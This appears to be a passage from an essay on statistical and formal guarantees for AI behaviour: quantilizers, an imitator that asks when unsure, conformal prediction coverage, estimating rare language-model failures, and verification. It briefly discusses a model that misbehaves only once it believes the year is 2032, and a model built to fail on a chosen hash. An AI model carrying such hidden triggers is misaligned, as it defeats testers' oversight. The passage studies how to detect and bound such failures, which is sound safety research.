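A similar bound holds for average harm, but only if benefits don't offset harms in the average. Suppose half of the reference actions do 10 units of harm and the other half do 10 units of good. The average is zero, so the bound would be 100 times zero, which is zero, but the top 1% by score may consist entirely of harmful actions.

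The limit also applies to success. If one reference action in a million solves a problem, a quantilizer with k = 100 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving it on each attempt.

#### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

An agent's own actions can also change its inputs, since a single mistake may lead to situations that never arose in training. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) studied an agent that imitates a demonstrator in this setting and never stops learning.

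1. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior probability for each. Whenever the demonstrator acts, it updates these probabilities.
2. It keeps a shortlist of probable models. To qualify, a model needs at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives.
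4. It acts with those probabilities and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator.

For example, if one shortlisted model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each, the imitator takes the first action 50% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and asks the remaining 20% of the time.

Let w be the prior probability of the correct model, and let p be the probability that some bad event happens within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. The correct model stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The probability that it does so *and* the bad event happens under the imitator is at most

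$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2 s}{27p}-3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3},\qquad s=|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where |𝒜| is the number of possible actions. This bound approaches zero as p does, but far more slowly than kp. Take two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.5 and α = 0.005. The bound then falls below 100% only if p is below about 10^−9230. There is also a chance of up to 1% that the correct model drops off the shortlist, and the bound doesn't cover that case. The theorem proves that sufficiently unlikely events remain unlikely, but it gives no useful figure for a one-in-a-million event.

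The imitator did much better in a small simulation. It recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the recommendations clearly departed from their tastes. It had about half a million models to choose from. Across 20 runs of roughly 12,300 requests each, it asked the demonstrator an average of 487 times, and no client quit.

The theorem assumes that the initial list includes the correct model, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider infeasible in many real settings. It also assumes that the demonstrator and the environment respond in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action. The developer has to set α well below w without knowing w.

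The number of questions may also be a problem. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the result, described a case where a different wrong model disagrees with the correct one at each decision. The imitator then needs about one question for every wrong model, so a prior of one in a billion for the correct model could mean a billion questions. One of the paper's authors agreed about the worst case but called it implausible, since most wrong models should make mistakes early and drop out quickly.

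### Coverage on average and coverage for each person

Statisticians have studied a closely related gap between averages and individuals in conformal prediction, a method that puts a range around a prediction. The doctor in the earlier example may want a range that contains a patient's drop in blood pressure with 90% probability.

1. The program fits any prediction rule to part of the data.
2. It applies the rule to 99 other patients and records the size of each error.
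3. It finds the 90th smallest error, say 6 units.
4. For a new patient, it predicts a range from 6 below the rule's prediction to 6 above.

If the new patient comes from the same population, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The proof works for any population and any prediction rule, although a bad rule produces wide ranges. It requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that the order of the patients carries no information. A change in the population can break the guarantee.

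This guarantee is an average over patients. If the ranges are right for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the population, and for 45% of the remaining tenth, the average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The method meets its guarantee, even though 55% of patients in the smaller group get a wrong range.

A method can guarantee 90% for every individual patient only by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result that if a method gives this guarantee for all populations, its ranges have infinite average length at almost every value of the patient's features that has probability zero by itself. Every value of a measurement on a continuous scale has probability zero by itself. The ranges must be this wide because no finite sample can rule out a sudden change in outcomes at exactly the new patient's features. *Conditional predictive inference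 with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reports that later work found similar limits for estimating the average or median outcome of a patient with such features.

#### The theorem for groups

Barber and colleagues asked whether it helps to protect only groups above a certain size. Let X be the new patient's features, Y the outcome and Ĉₙ(X) the range that a method gives after n examples. All examples and the new patient are independent draws from a population P. The requirement is

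$$\Pr\bigl[Y\notin\hat C_n(X)\,\big|\,X\in G\bigr]\ \le\ \alpha$$

for every population P and every group G that makes up at least a share δ of it. Their theorem states that if a method meets this requirement, then for every P in which no single value of X has positive probability,

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\text{length of }\hat C_n(X)\bigr]\ \ge\ \inf_{c\in[0,1]}\left\{\frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\;L_P(1-c\alpha\delta)\right\}$$

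Here L_P(1 − a) is the shortest average length that ranges can have while being right for at least a share 1 − a of the population P, even if their designer knows P exactly. The number c allows for methods that sometimes deliberately return an empty range.

Setting c = 1 gives L_P(1 − αδ), the length needed for an overall error rate of αδ. A method with that error rate meets the requirement, because the earlier bound on a group's failure rate, q ≤ e/p, is then at most αδ/δ = α. The theorem shows that no method can do substantially better without assumptions about the population.

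With α = 5% and δ = 10%, protecting every group requires ranges as long as those with 99.5% overall coverage. If the errors are normally distributed, these ranges are 43% longer than ranges with 95% coverage. With δ = 0.1%, they are about twice as long as the 95% ranges.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a chatbot, because its prompts are discrete and its behaviour is not a numerical range. A similar difficulty arises, though, because most long prompts occur only once, and tests of other prompts provide little evidence about them without further assumptions.

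Protecting a few groups chosen in advance, such as men under 25, is feasible with enough data from each. Protecting all groups of similar patients is harder. Suppose each group consists of the patients within some distance of a point in d dimensions. A slightly stronger version of the requirement then has the same lower limit on length whenever d is at least 2n + 1, where n is the sample size. With 4,096-dimensional activations, this condition holds for samples of up to 2,047.

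### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The bound kp is only useful if p is very small. Suppose a developer chooses a broad test population and assumes that no input is more than a million times as likely in use as in that population. To guarantee a failure rate below one in a million in use, the developer needs a rate below one in 10^12 in the test population, which is too low for ordinary testing to measure.

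Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model fails on a precisely specified population of inputs, under a precise definition of failure, when failures are too rare to measure by random sampling. One reason they give for studying it is that a change in the inputs can make a rare failure much more common.

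Importance sampling is the standard approach. The developer samples from a different population, in which failures are common, and corrects for the difference by weighting each sample by its probability in the original population divided by its probability in the new one. If failures have a probability of one in a million in the original population and one in ten in the new one, the failing samples have an average weight of 1/100,000. Multiplying 0.1 by this weight gives the original failure probability of one in a million.

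Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating the probability of rare failures in language models with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a failure when the model's top choice for the next token was a particular word fragment. The true probabilities, estimated from about 4.3 billion random samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,500 times. Importance sampling did best, followed by a method that split recorded activations into two parts and recombined them as if the parts were independent. Both beat random sampling.

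Importance sampling has to find failures before it can weight them. Wu and Hilton's counterexample is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled 256-bit summary of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the hash as random gives a sensible estimate of 2^−256 without any search. But a low estimate doesn't show that no such input exists, and an attacker who built the model to fail on that hash would know one.

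#### Results from 2026

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete responses. They used a difference of means to steer a model towards harmful responses, sampled from the steered model and weighted the results to correct for the steering. The steering doesn't have to work reliably on every input, because the weights correct for uneven effects, but poor steering makes the estimates noisier. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses.

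These estimates give the failure rate for one specific prompt, but only if somebody thinks to test it. If one prompt in 1,000 carries a serious risk, 5,000 new prompts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one. To predict the risk from untested prompts, Angell and colleagues used 30% of their paraphrases to forecast the worst case among the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but the two sets were a random split of the same collection, so the experiment didn't test changed inputs.

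In July, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a new method on Wu and Hilton's small models. The method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If each of six stages has a probability of one in ten given the one before, the event has a probability of one in a million. The method searches among activations instead of texts, using a distribution fitted to real activations. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events, while the recombination method tended to overestimate them. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one event to another, and its estimates were sometimes far too low where the fitted distribution was wrong.

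The new method did better than recombination, or about equally well, when overestimates and underestimates counted about the same. Recombination did better when underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety test.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that needs no second model. It samples from the original model and regularly shifts effort towards unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event. It was more efficient and reliable than random sampling on safety-related tasks, including with modern large models.

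#### Estimates without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to calculate failure rates from a network's weights instead of searching for failures. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write documents that convince the model of the date, but analysing its internals might show how it would behave if it were convinced.

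Wu, Lecomte and colleagues made progress on a much simpler case in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their program calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, using averages, covariances and higher-order statistics. It beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some tests, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. But the networks had random weights and normally distributed inputs. Hilton expects trained networks to be much harder, because training gives them structure that the calculation must account for.

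A researcher at ARC describes a plan to estimate a model's probability of catastrophe in this way and then train the model to lower it. The plan still lacks a way to find and use the structure of trained networks, a way to handle real-world inputs and a mathematical definition of good behaviour. Even a perfect estimate would be an average over a specified population of inputs.

### Proofs that cover every input

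Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a specified set, no matter how rare the input is or who chose it.

To guarantee a property for every input, the developer first has to define it precisely, which is feasible for "the output never exceeds 10" but not for "the reply is never harmful". Checking every input is usually impossible. For example, Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are more than 10^140 possible prompts of 30 tokens.

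Verification programs therefore often calculate with ranges that cover many inputs at once, but these ranges can become too wide to be useful. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a program that tracks only ranges ignores that both numbers are the same and computes a range from −2 to 2. Over many layers, this loss of precision can prevent the program from proving that a safe network is safe. More exact methods avoid some of this loss but take much more computing time.

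Smoothness bounds extend a test result to nearby inputs. Suppose behaviour is good when a score is above 0, the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and a tested input scores 2. Behaviour is then also good on every input less than 2/L away. If L is 0.5, that distance is 4. But if each of 30 layers can double the difference between two inputs, the simplest bound on L is 2^30, or about a billion, and the guaranteed distance shrinks to about two billionths.

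Developers can train a network to have a smaller L, but it then can't react as sharply to small changes in a prompt, and some of these, such as adding the word "not", should reverse the answer. Smoothness also makes individual guarantees possible in conformal prediction. Barber and colleagues note that if outcomes change smoothly with patients' features, coverage for each patient can approach the desired level as the sample grows. For any finite sample, this requires an assumption about smoothness that the data alone can't confirm.
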